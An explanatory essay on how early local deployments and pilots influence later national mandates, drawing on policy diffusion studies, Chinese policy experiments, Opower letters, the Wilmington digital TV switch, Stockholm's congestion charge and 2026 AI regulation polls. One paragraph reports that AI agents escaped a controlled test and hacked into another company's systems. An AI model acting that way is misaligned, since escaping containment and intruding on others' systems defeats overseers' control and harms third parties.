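# How early local deployments of a technology affect later national mandates

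## Early deployments, pilots and two kinds of mandate

A few towns, firms or groups of users usually take up a new technology first, often years before a national government makes a binding rule about it. An early deployment is this first, limited real-world use, before any national rule requires or governs the technology. Many early deployments happen because a town council votes for something or a company sees a market. Others are pilots, which a government or company sets up on purpose to learn from them or to prepare a wider deployment. How early deployments affect any later national rule is as much a political question as an engineering one. Political scientists have studied it mostly as policy diffusion, the spread of a policy from one government to another.

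A successful local deployment can make a national mandate more or less likely. Ministers can point to a town where the technology works to support a rule they want, or to argue that a rule they oppose is unnecessary. A deployment that works technically can also annoy enough people, or threaten enough businesses, that opponents organise and gain several years' practice before the national proposal arrives.

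### From a local deployment to a national rule

Four links connect the local deployment to the national rule: evidence, opinion, organised interests, and the legislature or regulator that decides. They may come in a different order, and a deployment can succeed at one link and fail at the next.

The most obvious product of an early deployment is evidence, such as figures on cost, breakdowns and side effects that nobody could have worked out in advance. But officials have to be willing to look at it. *Ideology, Learning, and Policy Diffusion* describes experiments in which municipal officials read about other cities' zoning and home foreclosure policies and could choose to learn more. Officials ideologically opposed to a policy were relatively unwilling to learn more, but became more willing when the description stressed that the policy had succeeded or that members of their own party had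 adopted it elsewhere. So people who already like an idea will be more likely to read about a pilot's good results, and a sceptic who does read about them may still not vote for it.

Opinions of a technology can change both among people who use it and among those who only hear about it. In Stockholm, the best-known case, most residents opposed a congestion charge before a 2006 trial and most supported it afterwards.

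Organised interests also respond to local events, and they can carry the dispute to a higher level of government. As American cities passed stricter limits on smoking, the tobacco industry sought preemption from state governments. Preemption means that a higher government's law displaces the laws of lower governments on the same matter. *The Mechanisms of Policy Diffusion* (Shipan and Volden, 2008) describes state preemption as an explicit industry strategy. Preemption can also be partial. Under floor preemption, the higher law displaces weaker local laws but leaves stricter ones in force, as *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (Broadband Breakfast, 2026) explains in connection with a bill in Congress. A smoking ban is a rule and not a technology, but researchers have measured the spread of American antismoking laws unusually well, which makes them useful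 for thinking about other cases.

The last link is a legislature or regulator with more problems than time. McCann, Shipan and Volden (2015) argue in *Top-Down Federalism* that legislators look for signals about which issues matter and which positions are popular, and that activity at another level of government provides them. Even a strong signal can go unanswered for a long time. *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*, in The Straits Times, reported a Reuters/Ipsos poll of September 2026 in which most respondents wanted federal officials to play a major role in setting safety standards for artificial intelligence. The House of Representatives was in recess until November, and in early December Keith (2026), in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*, was still describing states that legislated because no comprehensive federal law existed.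 Such local rules may make a national rule more likely (a snowball effect) or reduce the demand for one (a pressure-valve effect).

### Requiring a technology and restraining it

National rules about technology come in two kinds, and early deployments affect each kind differently. A use mandate requires people or firms to adopt a technology. Examples are laws that require water suppliers to add fluoride or car makers to fit air bags. A safety mandate imposes rules on those who make or run a technology but does not require anyone to adopt it.

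Utah's HB 286, a 2026 state bill, is a good indication of what a national AI safety mandate would contain. According to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026), the bill covered developers that train models with more than 10^26 computing operations, a threshold that only very large training runs pass. It would have required the largest of these developers to publish a safety plan and report safety incidents to a state office within 15 days, but it would not have required anyone in Utah to use AI.

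A smooth deployment helps supporters of a use mandate, who must show that the technology works well enough to impose on people who would rather not have it. It makes the case for a safety mandate harder, because supporters must show that the makers will cause harm if the law leaves them alone. A visible accident tends to have the opposite effects.

A smooth deployment is often weaker evidence of safety than it looks, and voters and legislators generally don't calculate how many failures it leaves possible. Suppose a system completes 1,000 independent runs without a serious failure. At 95% confidence, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 3 in 1,000, because a system with that rate would complete 1,000 runs without a serious failure about one time in twenty. If use then grew to ten million runs, that rate would produce about 30,000 serious failures.

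Voluntary promises by companies may weaken support for a rule even before the companies have built up a clean record. *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?* (Malhotra, Monin and Tomz, 2018) reports experiments on American voters, environmental activists and government officials. Participants said how far they supported strict environmental rules, such as a ban on plastic packaging for food and drink, before and after being told about voluntary steps that companies might take. The steps varied in depth (containers with 70% or 30% recycled content) and in breadth (all companies taking part, or half of them). Fairly modest steps reduced support for the strict rules in all three groups. In simulations reported in a later summary of the work (Malhotra, 2019), the side favouring regulation prevailed in 68% of cases when companies did nothing, 16% when the whole industry made a shallow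 commitment, and 4% when the whole industry made a deep one. Breadth mattered more than depth, so on these results an industry that wants to avoid a safety mandate would do better to get every firm to make a small commitment than to get half of them to make a large one.

However, these were packaging rules and hypothetical promises, and the opposite reaction is conceivable. A company's announcement that it is dealing with a danger could lead people who had never thought about that danger to want a law.

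American opinion on AI also does not closely fit the simple prediction that familiarity reduces demand for rules. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), released in March, 51% of adults said they had used AI tools to research a topic, up from 37% in April 2025. Over the same period, the share who thought the government was doing too little to regulate AI rose from 69% to 74%, and the share who expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives rose from 44% to 55%.

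Public concern about AI did not clearly rise after an accident that might have been expected to increase it. Over the summer of 2026, OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, revealed that its AI agents (programs that carry out tasks on their own) had escaped a controlled test and hacked into another company's systems. In the edition of Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) released at the end of September, the "more harm than good" share was 53%, about the same as in March. In the Reuters/Ipsos poll, the share who thought AI was having a negative impact on society rose from 36% in August to 39% in September, but with 1,277 respondents, chance alone could account for the increase. Opinion may have had little room left to move, since three-quarters of adults were already dissatisfied with the government before the accident. An accident may influence legislators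 and companies more than public opinion.

### Who resists, and what they resist

"Opposition" to a technology covers several largely unrelated attitudes. A resident may drink fluoridated water without concern but object to a law that forces it on every town. Another may want the strictest possible rule because they deeply distrust a technology. People who are more resistant to a technology can even be less resistant to a rule about it, as is usually the case with safety mandates.

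In polls on AI, support for regulation is distinct from opposition to the technology or to local projects. In September, 86% of adults told the Quinnipiac University Poll that they supported requiring AI companies to meet independent safety standards, even if this slowed development, and 9% opposed it. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) found that Americans would like AI development to slow down but not stop. Someone who uses a chatbot every day can still object to a data centre nearby. In Quinnipiac's March survey, adults opposed building an AI data centre in their own community by 65% to 24%, and 72% of the opponents gave electricity costs as part of the reason.

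Firms resist the two kinds of mandate for different reasons. A manufacturer may resist a use mandate because it has to build the technology and recover the cost. A developer subject to a safety mandate already sells the technology, so it resists the duties instead, and it may also care a good deal about which government imposes them. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports that the Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group for technology companies, opposed a broad AI bill in Connecticut at a committee hearing and then asked the governor to veto it. The governor signed it anyway. Yet the group's president, Matt Schruers, told the panel on which Keith reported that the industry wants a consistent national standard. A firm can oppose separate rules in fifty states and still support a single national rule, particularly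 if that rule is mild and replaces the state ones.

The public shows its resistance in surveys, referendums and elections, while firms show theirs in hearings, letters and lawsuits, where a few people can have a large effect. Governments also resist each other. Utah's HB 286 cleared a House committee without a dissenting vote, but died in the state Senate after the White House wrote that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill.

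### Why cause is hard to establish

Suppose ten cities adopt a technology, opinion in those cities improves, and five years later the national government requires it everywhere. There are at least three reasons to hesitate before concluding that the cities brought about the national rule.

Early adopters are self-selected, and Shipan and Volden note that earlier research found innovating cities to be larger, wealthier and more cosmopolitan than others. Residents of such cities might have come to support the technology even without an early deployment, and sooner than people elsewhere.

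The same pressures may also have produced both the local deployment and the national rule. If a medical discovery alarms everyone at once, cities will act a year before the national government because they are quicker, and the sequence will look like influence. *A Formal Model of Learning and Policy Diffusion* makes this point with a two-period model of governments that know where a policy stands ideologically but not how well it works. In one version, governments learn only from their own experience. In the other, they also learn from each other's experiments. The two versions produce such similar patterns of adoption that much of the accepted evidence for diffusion could have come from governments that were not learning from one another.

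Higher levels of government can also influence lower ones. McCann and colleagues found that congressional hearings and bills on smoking between 1975 and 2000 prompted states to pass their own laws, even when Congress passed nothing, but only in states with professional legislatures and strong advocacy groups. When North Carolina preempted local smoking rules, it gave localities three months to pass rules that would survive. Shipan and Volden report that localities passed 89 in that window, compared with 16 in all the years before. Someone who only counted local rules up to the date preemption took effect might conclude that a surge of local rules had pushed the state to act, when the state law had caused the surge.

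Researchers have four main ways around these problems, none of them complete. The simplest is to repeat a survey. The Pew Research Center (2026) has asked Americans the same question about AI in daily life for several years, and found 50% more concerned than excited in June 2025 and 52% in June 2026. The latest figure has a margin of error of 1.8 points, so this is no clear change. When each round draws a new sample, a shift may also reflect different respondents rather than changed minds. A panel survey avoids this by interviewing the same people again. Of the 1,320 adults whom the Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) interviewed in June and July 2026, 1,241 had also taken part in the previous round that winter. But even a perfect panel can show only that people changed, not that the deployment changed them, because other things also happened to them in the meantime.

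Comparing places that tried the technology with places that did not deals with part of that problem. Suppose support rises from 40% to 55% in a town that tries a technology, and from 40% to 48% in a similar town that does not. Subtracting the second town's 8-point rise from the first town's 15-point rise leaves an estimated effect of 7 points. This estimate assumes that support would have changed by the same amount in both towns without the trial. That assumption is the biggest concern because the first town volunteered.

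Statistical models of when governments adopt a rule take in many places at once. Shipan and Volden used the standard version, event history analysis, on three types of antismoking law in the 675 largest American cities between 1975 and 2000. For each type of law, a city enters the data once a year with the value 0. In the year in which it passes the law it gets a 1, and after that it leaves the data. The model then estimates

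Pr(city adopts in year *t* | city has not adopted before *t*)

from conditions in the city and around it. To capture learning, they used the share of the state's population that already lived under such a local law. For economic competition they added up the people in cities within ten miles that had no such law, and divided by the city's own population. A small town beside a city five times its size scores 5 if neither has a law, and the city scores 0.2, since the town has more restaurant customers to lose. Imitation depended on whether the nearest bigger city in the state had acted, and coercion on whether the state had passed a law or preempted local ones. Seven further measures of the cities themselves helped to separate influence from mere similarity.

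Shipan and Volden found evidence for all four mechanisms, with imitation fading faster than the others. But their study measures the opportunity to learn, not learning itself. They defend this by arguing that antismoking laws worked and that cities seldom repealed them, though they concede that the method suits disputed policies less well. Many technologies are disputed in this way. This kind of model also has very little data on national rules unless it compares many countries, because hundreds of cities can adopt a law but each country has one national government, which acts once or not at all. Much of the evidence on the step from local to national adoption therefore comes from case histories.

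Experiments solve the problem of self-selection because the researcher decides which description each participant reads. A city that adopts early may be unusual, but a participant who happens to read about a broad voluntary programme is no different, on average, from one who reads about a narrow one. The packaging experiments can therefore support a causal claim that no poll could. They are less realistic, however, because Malhotra and colleagues could only measure what people said they wanted after reading a description, not what they would want after living for three years with a programme that only partly worked, while its opponents were organising.

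## What a pilot teaches a national government, and where it misleads

An experiment that assigns households at random can show what a policy did in one town. A national government needs to know what it would do in all the others, and the town that ran the experiment may be unusual. Allcott (2015), in *Site Selection Bias in Program Evaluation*, calls this problem site selection bias, which can occur when the probability that a site adopts or evaluates a programme is correlated with the programme's effect there. A site can be a town, a hospital or an electricity company, and much the same problem arises with the drivers who get the first air bags or the firms that test an AI model before its release.

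Pilot sites can differ from the rest of the country without biasing the results, as long as the differences don't affect how well the policy works. For example, it doesn't matter that a pilot town is older and prettier than most if the policy works equally well in newer, plainer towns.

### The arithmetic of an unrepresentative pilot

A short formula gives the size of the error:

pilot average − national average = Cov(effect, selection) / (share of sites selected) + extra effort

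"Effect" is what the policy would achieve at a site with ordinary effort. "Selection" is 1 for a site with a pilot and 0 for a site without one. Their covariance, Cov, is positive when pilots tend to go to places where the policy works well. It equals the average of effect times selection across all sites, minus the national average effect times the share of sites selected. "Extra effort" is the improvement in results that comes from unusually hard work during the pilot and ends with it.

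Suppose a policy would produce a gain of 10 in 20 of a country's 100 towns and a gain of 4 in the other 80. The national average gain is (20 × 10 + 80 × 4) / 100 = 5.2. The government runs ten pilots, and eight happen to be in towns that gain 10. The pilot average is then (8 × 10 + 2 × 4) / 10 = 8.8, which is 3.6 too high. The formula gives the same error: the average of effect times selection is 88 / 100 = 0.88, the national average times the share of towns selected is 5.2 × 0.1 = 0.52, and the difference of 0.36 divided by 0.1 is 3.6. If local officials also work harder during the pilot than they will afterwards, and this adds 1 to each town's result, the government sees an average of 9.8, nearly twice the true figure.

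An error of this size can reverse a decision. If the policy costs 7 per town, the pilots appear to show a net gain of 2.8 per town, while a national mandate would lose 1.8 per town. The government would do best to adopt the policy only in the 20 favourable towns, but it can't learn that from the average.

Running more pilots does not help if the government chooses them in the same way. With 20 pilots, 16 of them in favourable towns, the average is still 8.8. Choosing ten towns at random would give 5.2 on average, although about one draw in ten would include no favourable towns. A government can avoid this by choosing two favourable towns and eight others, but it often runs a pilot because it doesn't know which towns are favourable.

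### Rich sites and extra effort in China

The largest body of evidence on policy pilots comes from China, where the central government has since the 1980s tried many new policies at a few "experimentation points" before deciding whether to adopt them nationally. Wang and Yang (2021), in *Policy Experimentation in China*, used 19,812 official documents to identify 633 of these experiments between 1980 and 2020. In 80.7% of them, the participating sites had a higher average local GDP per person than the other sites in the year before the experiment began. Random choice would produce that result about half the time. The gap was statistically significant at the 10% level in 50.5% of the experiments, compared with the roughly 10% expected under random choice.

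China's main planning agency asks for fairly representative sites, but the experiments tilted towards rich ones. The tilt was slightly weaker for complex experiments than for simple ones, which weakens the defence that complicated policies need the more capable governments of rich areas. Career incentives seem to explain more of it. Taking part in a successful experiment was associated with a 22.3% higher chance of promotion for local leaders, and prefectures (the level of government below the province) joined more experiments when their leaders had more to gain from a promotion. Ministers also favoured provinces where they had once worked, with their ministries assigning 28.8% more experiments to those provinces after they took office. Wang and Yang estimate that misaligned incentives of this sort account for nearly half of the tilt.

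Local governments also spent more to make the pilots succeed. Each additional experiment raised a county's spending in the relevant category, such as agriculture or infrastructure, by about 5%. Wang and Yang isolated this increase by comparing that spending with the county's other spending in the same year and with other counties' spending in the same category. When the policies went national, counties that had not been pilot sites did not raise their spending similarly.

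All this would do little harm if the central government allowed for it when judging the results. Wang and Yang tested whether it did by looking at windfalls in land revenue. Chinese counties earn money by converting farmland to other uses, and the amount depends partly on the slope of their land and on national interest rates, neither of which affects whether a policy such as crop insurance is a good idea. When a pilot county's land revenue doubled for these reasons, the policy on trial became 2.9 percentage points more likely to go national. When a new local leader took over during a pilot and had career incentives one standard deviation stronger than the predecessor's, the chance of national adoption rose by 7.1 percentage points. Neither change altered the policy itself, so the central government was apparently crediting the policy with the effects of extra money and more ambitious leaders.

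Wang and Yang estimate that the policies that did go national had 74% smaller effects on economic growth outside the pilot sites than in them. The effects would probably have shrunk somewhat even if the sites had been representative and the effort ordinary. A government that adopts the policies with the best pilot results will tend to adopt some that did well by luck, and that luck won't carry over to other places.

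The central government did not adopt a national policy after 46.1% of the experiments. One of these tested a reform that let counties deal directly with their province on budgets, without going through the prefecture. It began mainly in richer counties and later spread to poorer ones, eventually including more than 1,100. Richer counties gained and poorer ones did worse, and Wang and Yang project a net effect of zero if the reform had covered the whole country. The results would have looked far better if the experiment had stopped after its first two years, when the sites were much richer than average. A pilot can therefore correct some of its bias if it continues long enough to reach unfavourable places.

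Wang and Yang (2025) published the study in the *Journal of Political Economy* under the same title and with the same three main findings. Pilots took place in richer sites, they received extra effort, and the central government did not fully allow for either. Wang and Yang did not test whether China would have done better without pilots.

*Laboratories of Autocracy* (Luo, Wang and Yang, 2026) comes closer to that question, using 3.7 million policy documents from 2004 to 2020. About 80% of new policy ideas started with local governments, and the central government took up nearly a quarter of these. From 2013, the central government took more control. Its average directive spread to nearly three times as many prefectures as before, and local governments became twice as likely to copy directives word for word. Local officials had good reason to comply, because quick compliance had replaced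 innovation as a way to improve their chances of promotion.

Top-down industrial policies fitted local industry and investment 18–22% less well, and some provinces with little wind ended up with wind farms. Luo and colleagues estimate that the mismatch cost about ¥400 billion in lost output, and that the total costs of centralisation were more than four times its benefits. So even a biased pilot may be better than a directive that nobody has adapted to local conditions. However, these estimates are for industrial policy, where local conditions matter a great deal. They may be a poor guide to rules that are useful mainly because they are the same everywhere, such as a broadcasting standard.

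### Why repeating the trial may not be enough

Site selection bias can occur even when no political careers are at stake. Opower, an American company, sent households letters comparing their electricity use with their neighbours' and suggesting ways to save. By February 2013, 58 electric utilities had tested the letters at 111 sites with 8.6 million households. The households that got letters were chosen at random at every site, so each result was a sound estimate for its own site.

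At the first ten sites, the letters cut electricity use by about 1.7%. Allcott used detailed data on the 508,000 households there to predict the average effect at the next 101 sites, adjusting for differences such as house size and heating. The true effect at the later sites was 1.26%. His two methods overestimated it by 0.41 and 0.66 percentage points, an error worth $560–920 million of electricity in the first year of a national programme. One of the adjustments made the prediction worse. Homes with electric heating had responded more strongly to the letters, and the later sites had more of them, so the model predicted larger savings than at the first ten sites, but the savings were smaller.

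Opower's founders talked to between 50 and 100 utilities to sign up the first ten, and they had little idea where the letters would work best, so they did not rig the early trials by picking favorable sites. But utilities in richer and more environmentally minded areas were more likely to agree, and their customers were more likely to respond. Many utilities also began with their heaviest users, who had more to save. Investor-owned utilities, whose customers responded less, mostly joined later, after others had shown that the letters worked and conservation requirements had become stricter. The utility characteristics that Allcott could measure together explained just under a third of the decline in the letters' effect between early and late sites, so a government with the same data could not have corrected for most of it.

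The decline in effects had started before Opower's first programme. In an earlier academic study, researchers hung similar comparisons on the doors of about 300 homes in a wealthy California suburb and found effects three to six times as large as those at Opower's first ten sites.

Allcott does not fault the utilities, since a utility that can send only a limited number of letters should send them to the people most likely to respond. But this way of running an early deployment is a poor way to predict the effect of a mandate. Choosing sites at random works much better for prediction. When Allcott drew sites at random from the 111, even fairly small samples gave useful predictions of the overall average. Taking the sites in the order they had joined gave larger errors until nearly all of them were included.

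Randomly chosen sites are hard to recruit. Researchers evaluating an American job training programme in the 1980s hoped to choose sites at random, but only 16 of the 200 they approached took part. A central government can assign pilots instead. In China, the assigned sites were closer to representative than the volunteer sites, but assignment also let ministers favour old connections.

Results may also shrink because people hear mostly about the trials that found large effects. DellaVigna and Linos (2022), in *RCTs to Scale*, collected all 126 trials that two large American "nudge units" had run on 23 million people. Nudge units test small changes in how public bodies deal with people, to get more of them to take up a service or pay a bill. Such changes raised take-up by an average of 8.7 percentage points in trials published in academic journals, but by less in the nudge units' own trials.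 DellaVigna and Linos attribute about 70% of the gap to selective publication, made worse by small samples. Small trials of a weak policy usually find no effect and go unpublished, and the few that reach a journal are those that overestimated the effect.

A minister who hears about pilots from their supporters is in much the same position as a reader of those journals. According to *Scaling Nudges* (2025), hundreds of organisations around the world had already taken up nudging because of early successes by the time the smaller effects became clear. One cheap remedy may be to ask people who work in the field what results they expect. When DellaVigna and Linos had forecasters guess the results of the nudge units' trials, most guessed too high, but those who worked on nudges for a living were almost perfectly calibrated.

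### When local governments volunteer

In a federal country, local governments mostly decide for themselves whether to go first. DellaVigna and Kim (2025), in *Policy Diffusion and Polarization across U.S. States*, found little sign of selection by wealth, although volunteers tend to be unusual and one might expect more selection than in China. They counted how often each state was among the first-year adopters of 602 state policies from the 1950s to 2020. Larger and richer states were no more likely to lead. California came top, but Connecticut was also among the leaders, while Texas and Florida were in the middle. Of the economic and demographic measures, only the share of people living in cities was related to how often a state led.

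This is good news for a federal government that wants to learn from the states, but it does not rule out site selection bias. DellaVigna and Kim measured which states adopt policies first and could not observe how well most of the policies worked. A state of average wealth could still gain more than others from the policy it pioneers.

Politics also increasingly influences which states provide the evidence. Since 1990, states that vote more Republican have been more likely to introduce policies that other Republican states later adopt, and the same is true of Democratic states. By the 2010s, the best predictor of whether a state run by one party would adopt a policy was whether other states run by that party had, ahead of whether its neighbours had. If a policy works better where officials believe in it, a federal government that judges it by the first ten states to adopt it may well overestimate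 how well it would work nationally.

The bias can also go the other way. The recent expansion of Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people on low incomes, spread mainly through Democratic states, although a larger share of people in Republican states stood to benefit. The covariance in the formula would therefore be negative, so results per resident from the early states would tend to understate what the expansion could do in the rest.

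Relying on volunteers may also produce too few pilots. *Experimentation in Federal Systems* (Callander and Harstad, 2015) models local governments that can learn from each other's experiments. Each is tempted to free-ride by letting another government pay for an experiment and then copying the result. Suppose a trial costs a town 3 and produces information worth 2 to each of five towns, including the one that runs it. The information is worth 10 in total, but the town that pays for the trial would lose 1, so no town runs it.

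A related problem is that local trials can differ too much from one another. A town can tailor its policy so closely to its own circumstances that its neighbours learn almost nothing from it and have to run their own trials. The first town may prefer this, since it wants to learn from their trials too. But five towns will learn less from testing five unrelated schemes than from testing versions of the same one.

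A central government can change these incentives. If it pays 2 of the trial's cost of 3, the town that runs it gains 1. It can also announce that it will eventually make the best local policy the national rule, which gives each town a reason to try a policy the others could accept. If the government imposes one policy on every town before any has experimented, it has no tested policies to choose from.

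China's central government promotes officials for experimenting, and Wang and Yang suggest that this can produce too many experiments. The leaders with the strongest career incentives issued plans that differed more from those of earlier participants in the same experiment, presumably because copying earlier plans does not earn promotion. Luo and colleagues found that cities whose leaders were rivals for promotion were less likely to learn from each other.

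### The digital television rehearsal in Wilmington

Governments also run pilots when they have already decided on the national rule and want to find out what will go wrong. Congress had ordered every full-power television station in the United States to stop analogue broadcasts by 17 February 2009. Viewers with an antenna and an older set would need a converter box, and the government offered $40 coupons towards the cost. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates broadcasting, looked for an area that would switch early. At noon on 8 September 2008, the full-power commercial stations in and around Wilmington, North Carolina, switched permanently to digital (FCC, *Wilmington, North Carolina Area Digital Transition*, 2008).

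The FCC picked Wilmington because its stations were willing to switch to digital early. In Next TV's *The Wilmington Project*, published shortly before the switch, FCC chairman Kevin Martin said that only a handful of markets were ready and that no other had volunteered. Wilmington was also an easy place to make the switch, because the land is flat, which helps digital reception, and about 93% of the market had cable or satellite. Only 10,000 to 15,000 viewers, in a market of about 175,000, relied on analogue signals through an antenna. Barry Goodstadt of Centris, a market research firm, said the FCC should have chosen somewhere with hills.

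Wilmington was a favourable site, and it also received much more help than the rest of the country could expect. The city's mayor told a Senate committee that the FCC had set up a local office and given each of the five counties its own staff member, who visited festivals, churches and centres for the elderly (Saffo, 2008). A broadcasters' survey found that by late August 77% of residents knew the cutoff date. When the stations simulated the cutoff for one minute, the local NBC station, WECT, received no calls from viewers.

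The actual switch in Wilmington led to more calls. The FCC's helpline took 1,200 in the first two days and 1,800 by the end of the first week, and hundreds of other people called broadcasters and other call centres. *House Panel Hears Wilmington Lessons*, in TV Technology, reports that members drew opposite conclusions from these figures at a House hearing later that month. Cliff Stearns, the senior Republican on the panel, pointed out that the first 1,200 calls came to only 0.5% of the community. Anna Eshoo, a Democrat, took the same numbers as a warning of a flood of problems in February.

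Both readings are possible because the result depends on which group one compares the calls with. Most people in Wilmington had cable or satellite and were not supposed to notice the switch. The 1,200 calls amount to between 8% and 12% of the 10,000 to 15,000 who depended on an antenna. This figure is also rough, because some callers with cable probably wanted help with a second television and some people with a blank screen never called the FCC. But it is a much better guide to what would happen in places where more people used antennas.

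The calls were more useful for what people said in them. Saffo reported that most callers had connected their converter boxes properly but did not know they had to make the box scan for channels, in some cases a second time after the switch. The city itself received more than 300 calls in the first week, too many for the one person answering the phone. About a fifth of the callers needed a home visit, and the fire department made these visits because residents who were wary of strangers would let firefighters in. City officials had expected mainly elderly and disabled callers, but after a while many were neither.

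Viewers did not cause all the problems. WECT moved its transmitter as part of the change, and people outside the Wilmington market who had received the station lost it. Martin had estimated that 5% of antenna viewers would have antenna problems. He now told the House panel that in 15% of the country's markets some viewers would lose at least one channel.

An easy site is better for finding faults of this kind. If people in Wilmington did not know about scanning after four months of FCC staff at their festivals, people elsewhere were unlikely to know either. Successes in Wilmington were much weaker evidence, because they might have happened only there. Michael Copps, the FCC commissioner who had first suggested a test city, had regretted before the switch that other kinds of places would not get full tests.

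The test produced mostly practical advice. Saffo told other cities to have trained people ready to answer the phone, since callers became frustrated with voicemail and busy signals. Meredith Attwell Baker, who ran the coupon programme, said the message to the public should now be to "apply, buy and try", so that people would install their boxes before the deadline. A government auditor told the House panel that Baker's agency had no plan for the surge of coupon requests he expected near the deadline, and the panel's chairman asked Baker for more details. Politicians could use the test to ask better questions even if they disagreed about whether it had gone well.

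In February 2009, shortly before the deadline, Congress postponed the national switch until 12 June. This was five months after the Wilmington test, and a new president had taken office in between, so the order of events does not show that the test caused the delay.

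## Why opinion changes once people live with a technology

Residents who have to live with an early deployment of a technology often end up liking it more than they expected. This change in opinion among people with direct experience is the experience effect. The demonstration effect, by contrast, is a change in what other people believe, want or do after seeing the deployment from outside.

Road charging provides some of the best evidence on both, because researchers have asked residents about it before, during and after. It isn't obvious why people vote against a charge beforehand if they end up in favour of it.

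### Why voters refuse what they would later keep

In *Resistance to Reform*, Fernandez and Rodrik (1991) showed that a majority can reject a policy that a majority would later want to keep, even if nobody is afraid of risk or makes a mistake. This can happen simply because some of the people who would gain from the policy don't know beforehand that they will.

Suppose 100 people vote on a road charge. Forty of them know they would gain 1 each, perhaps because they travel by bus and the buses would run faster. Of the other 60, 20 would gain 1 and 40 would lose 1, but none of them knows which. Each of the 60 therefore expects to lose one third on average, (20 × 1 − 40 × 1) / 60, and votes no. The charge fails by 60 votes to 40, although it would have produced a total gain of 20. If it were introduced anyway, the 20 people who gained without expecting to would join the original 40 in supporting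 it, and the charge would survive a second vote by 60 to 40.

The same people would also refuse a trial, so somebody has to impose it. Suppose the proposal is to charge for one year and then vote on whether to continue for nine more. Each of the 60 expects to lose a third during the trial year. They also know that 60 people will then vote to continue, so they expect to lose another third in each of the nine years that follow. They would learn from the trial whether they personally win or lose, but the losers could not act on it because the winners would outvote them.

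A short trial can even be harder to accept than a permanent policy. In Fernandez and Rodrik's full model, which concerns cuts in import tariffs, workers must spend money to find out how well they would do in the industry that benefits. That expense may be worth it for a wage that lasts, but not for one that disappears at the next vote. Similarly, a driver has little reason to look for a job nearer home to avoid a charge that may end in seven months.

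Uncertainty can also lead people to adopt a policy they will regret. Suppose 10 people are sure to gain 3, while 20 of the other 90 will gain 3 and 70 will lose 0.67. If none of the 90 knows who will gain, each expects a gain of about 0.15. Everyone votes yes, but 70 people soon learn that the policy hurts them and can vote to repeal it. Voters who reject a policy don't learn how it would have affected them, so they will reject it again next time. Mistaken rejections are therefore more likely to persist than mistaken adoptions, an asymmetry Fernandez and Rodrik call status quo bias.

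Authoritarian governments in Taiwan, South Korea, Chile and Turkey opened their economies to trade against the wishes of businesses, which later became the strongest defenders of the new policies. But later approval doesn't prove that the earlier resistance was a mistake. In his comment *Resistance to Reform* (2004), Antonio Ciccone argued that people move into the activities a reform rewards and then vote to keep it, even if they would have rejected it beforehand had they fully known its consequences. For example, someone who has sold their car and moved next to a station will defend a road charge whether or not it was a good idea.

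The option to reverse a policy is worth more when people are unsure whether it will work at all. In *The Design of Reform Packages under Uncertainty*, Dewatripont and Roland (1995) modelled both this uncertainty and uncertainty about individual outcomes, with Eastern Europe's economic reforms in mind. They found that a gradual package can be easier to start than a sudden one.

For example, a reform might have an even chance of leaving every voter better off by 1 or worse off by 1.5. If nobody can undo it, each voter expects to lose 0.25 and votes no. But suppose the government first offers a small step that has a fifth of the effect and reveals whether the reform works. If it works, each voter gains 0.2 and then the full 1. If it doesn't, each voter loses 0.3 and the reform stops there. The expected result is half of 1.2 minus half of 0.3, a gain of 0.45, so everyone votes yes. They would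 still vote no if dismantling a failed first step would set each of them back by more than 0.9.

All the voters in this case would want to stop in the same circumstances. A later vote would not protect any of the 60 uncertain voters in the earlier example, because the majority would continue the charge even if that voter lost by it. A promise to hold a vote after a trial should therefore reassure people who think a policy will fail, but not people who think it will succeed at their expense.

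Dewatripont and Roland also found that a government should order the steps of a reform so that each creates supporters for the next. This is a reason to start with the part that has the most visible winners, though doing so will also make the rest of the reform look better than it is.

### The trial that Stockholm did not ask for

Stockholm's trial of congestion charges was imposed much as the voting model would predict. According to *The Stockholm congestion pricing syndrome* (Eliasson, 2014), planners and economists had long recommended charges without success. In the early 1990s, tolls were part of a plan to pay for new infrastructure. The plan later collapsed, but it had interested environmentalists and the Green party.

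Before the 2002 election, Stockholm's Social Democratic mayor promised that there would be no road tolls in the next term. Her party won both the city and national elections but needed the Greens to govern the country. In return, the Greens demanded a full-scale trial of congestion charges in Stockholm, and the Social Democrats agreed. The head of the city's Congestion Charging Office later described how the local party had felt about the project, calling it "the most expensive way ever devised to commit political suicide" (Eliasson, 2014, *The Stockholm congestion charges*).

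The opposition called for a referendum, confident of winning it. The Social Democrats quietly liked the idea too, since people could then vote against the charge and still vote for the party. The referendum was set for after the trial, alongside the September 2006 election, and Eliasson considers this timing crucial. Support had fallen from 43% in 2004 to 34% just before the trial, and a referendum at that point would almost certainly have ended the plan for the charge.

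Charging began in January 2006 at 18 points that formed a cordon around the inner city. Drivers paid the equivalent of €1 to €2 each time they crossed it on a weekday between 6.30 and 18.30, up to €6 a day. Officials had aimed to reduce traffic across the cordon by 10–15%. Traffic fell at once and settled at about 22% below the 2005 level, and congestion fell by 30–50%.

Newspaper coverage of the charge quickly became more favorable once the trial began. The share of negative articles fell from 39% before the trial to 22% during it, while the share of positive articles rose from 3% to 42%.

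In the referendum, 53% of valid votes in the city were for keeping the charge. Some neighbouring municipalities held their own non-binding votes, and including these gives a majority against it. But only municipalities with centre-right majorities, where polls already showed opposition, held these votes, so the combined figure is not a fair measure of the region either.

The centre-right won power in both the city and the country on the same day. Its parties had promised to respect the referendum, and they brought the charge back in August 2007, about a year after the trial ended. By then it was part of a ten-year infrastructure agreement worth around €10 billion, with its revenue set aside for a motorway bypass. In 2013 these former opponents agreed to raise the charge, and the left and the Greens complained only that this should have happened sooner.

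Six surveys followed opinion through all of this. The figures leave out people who answered "don't know".

| Survey | Area | Would vote yes | State of the charge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2004 | County | 43% | Trial planned |
| 2005 | County | 34% | Trial about to start |
| April 2006 | County | 53% | Four months into the trial |
| December 2007 | City | 65% | In force again for about four months |
| 2010 | City | 67% | Permanent |
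| 2011 | Urban core | 68% | Permanent |

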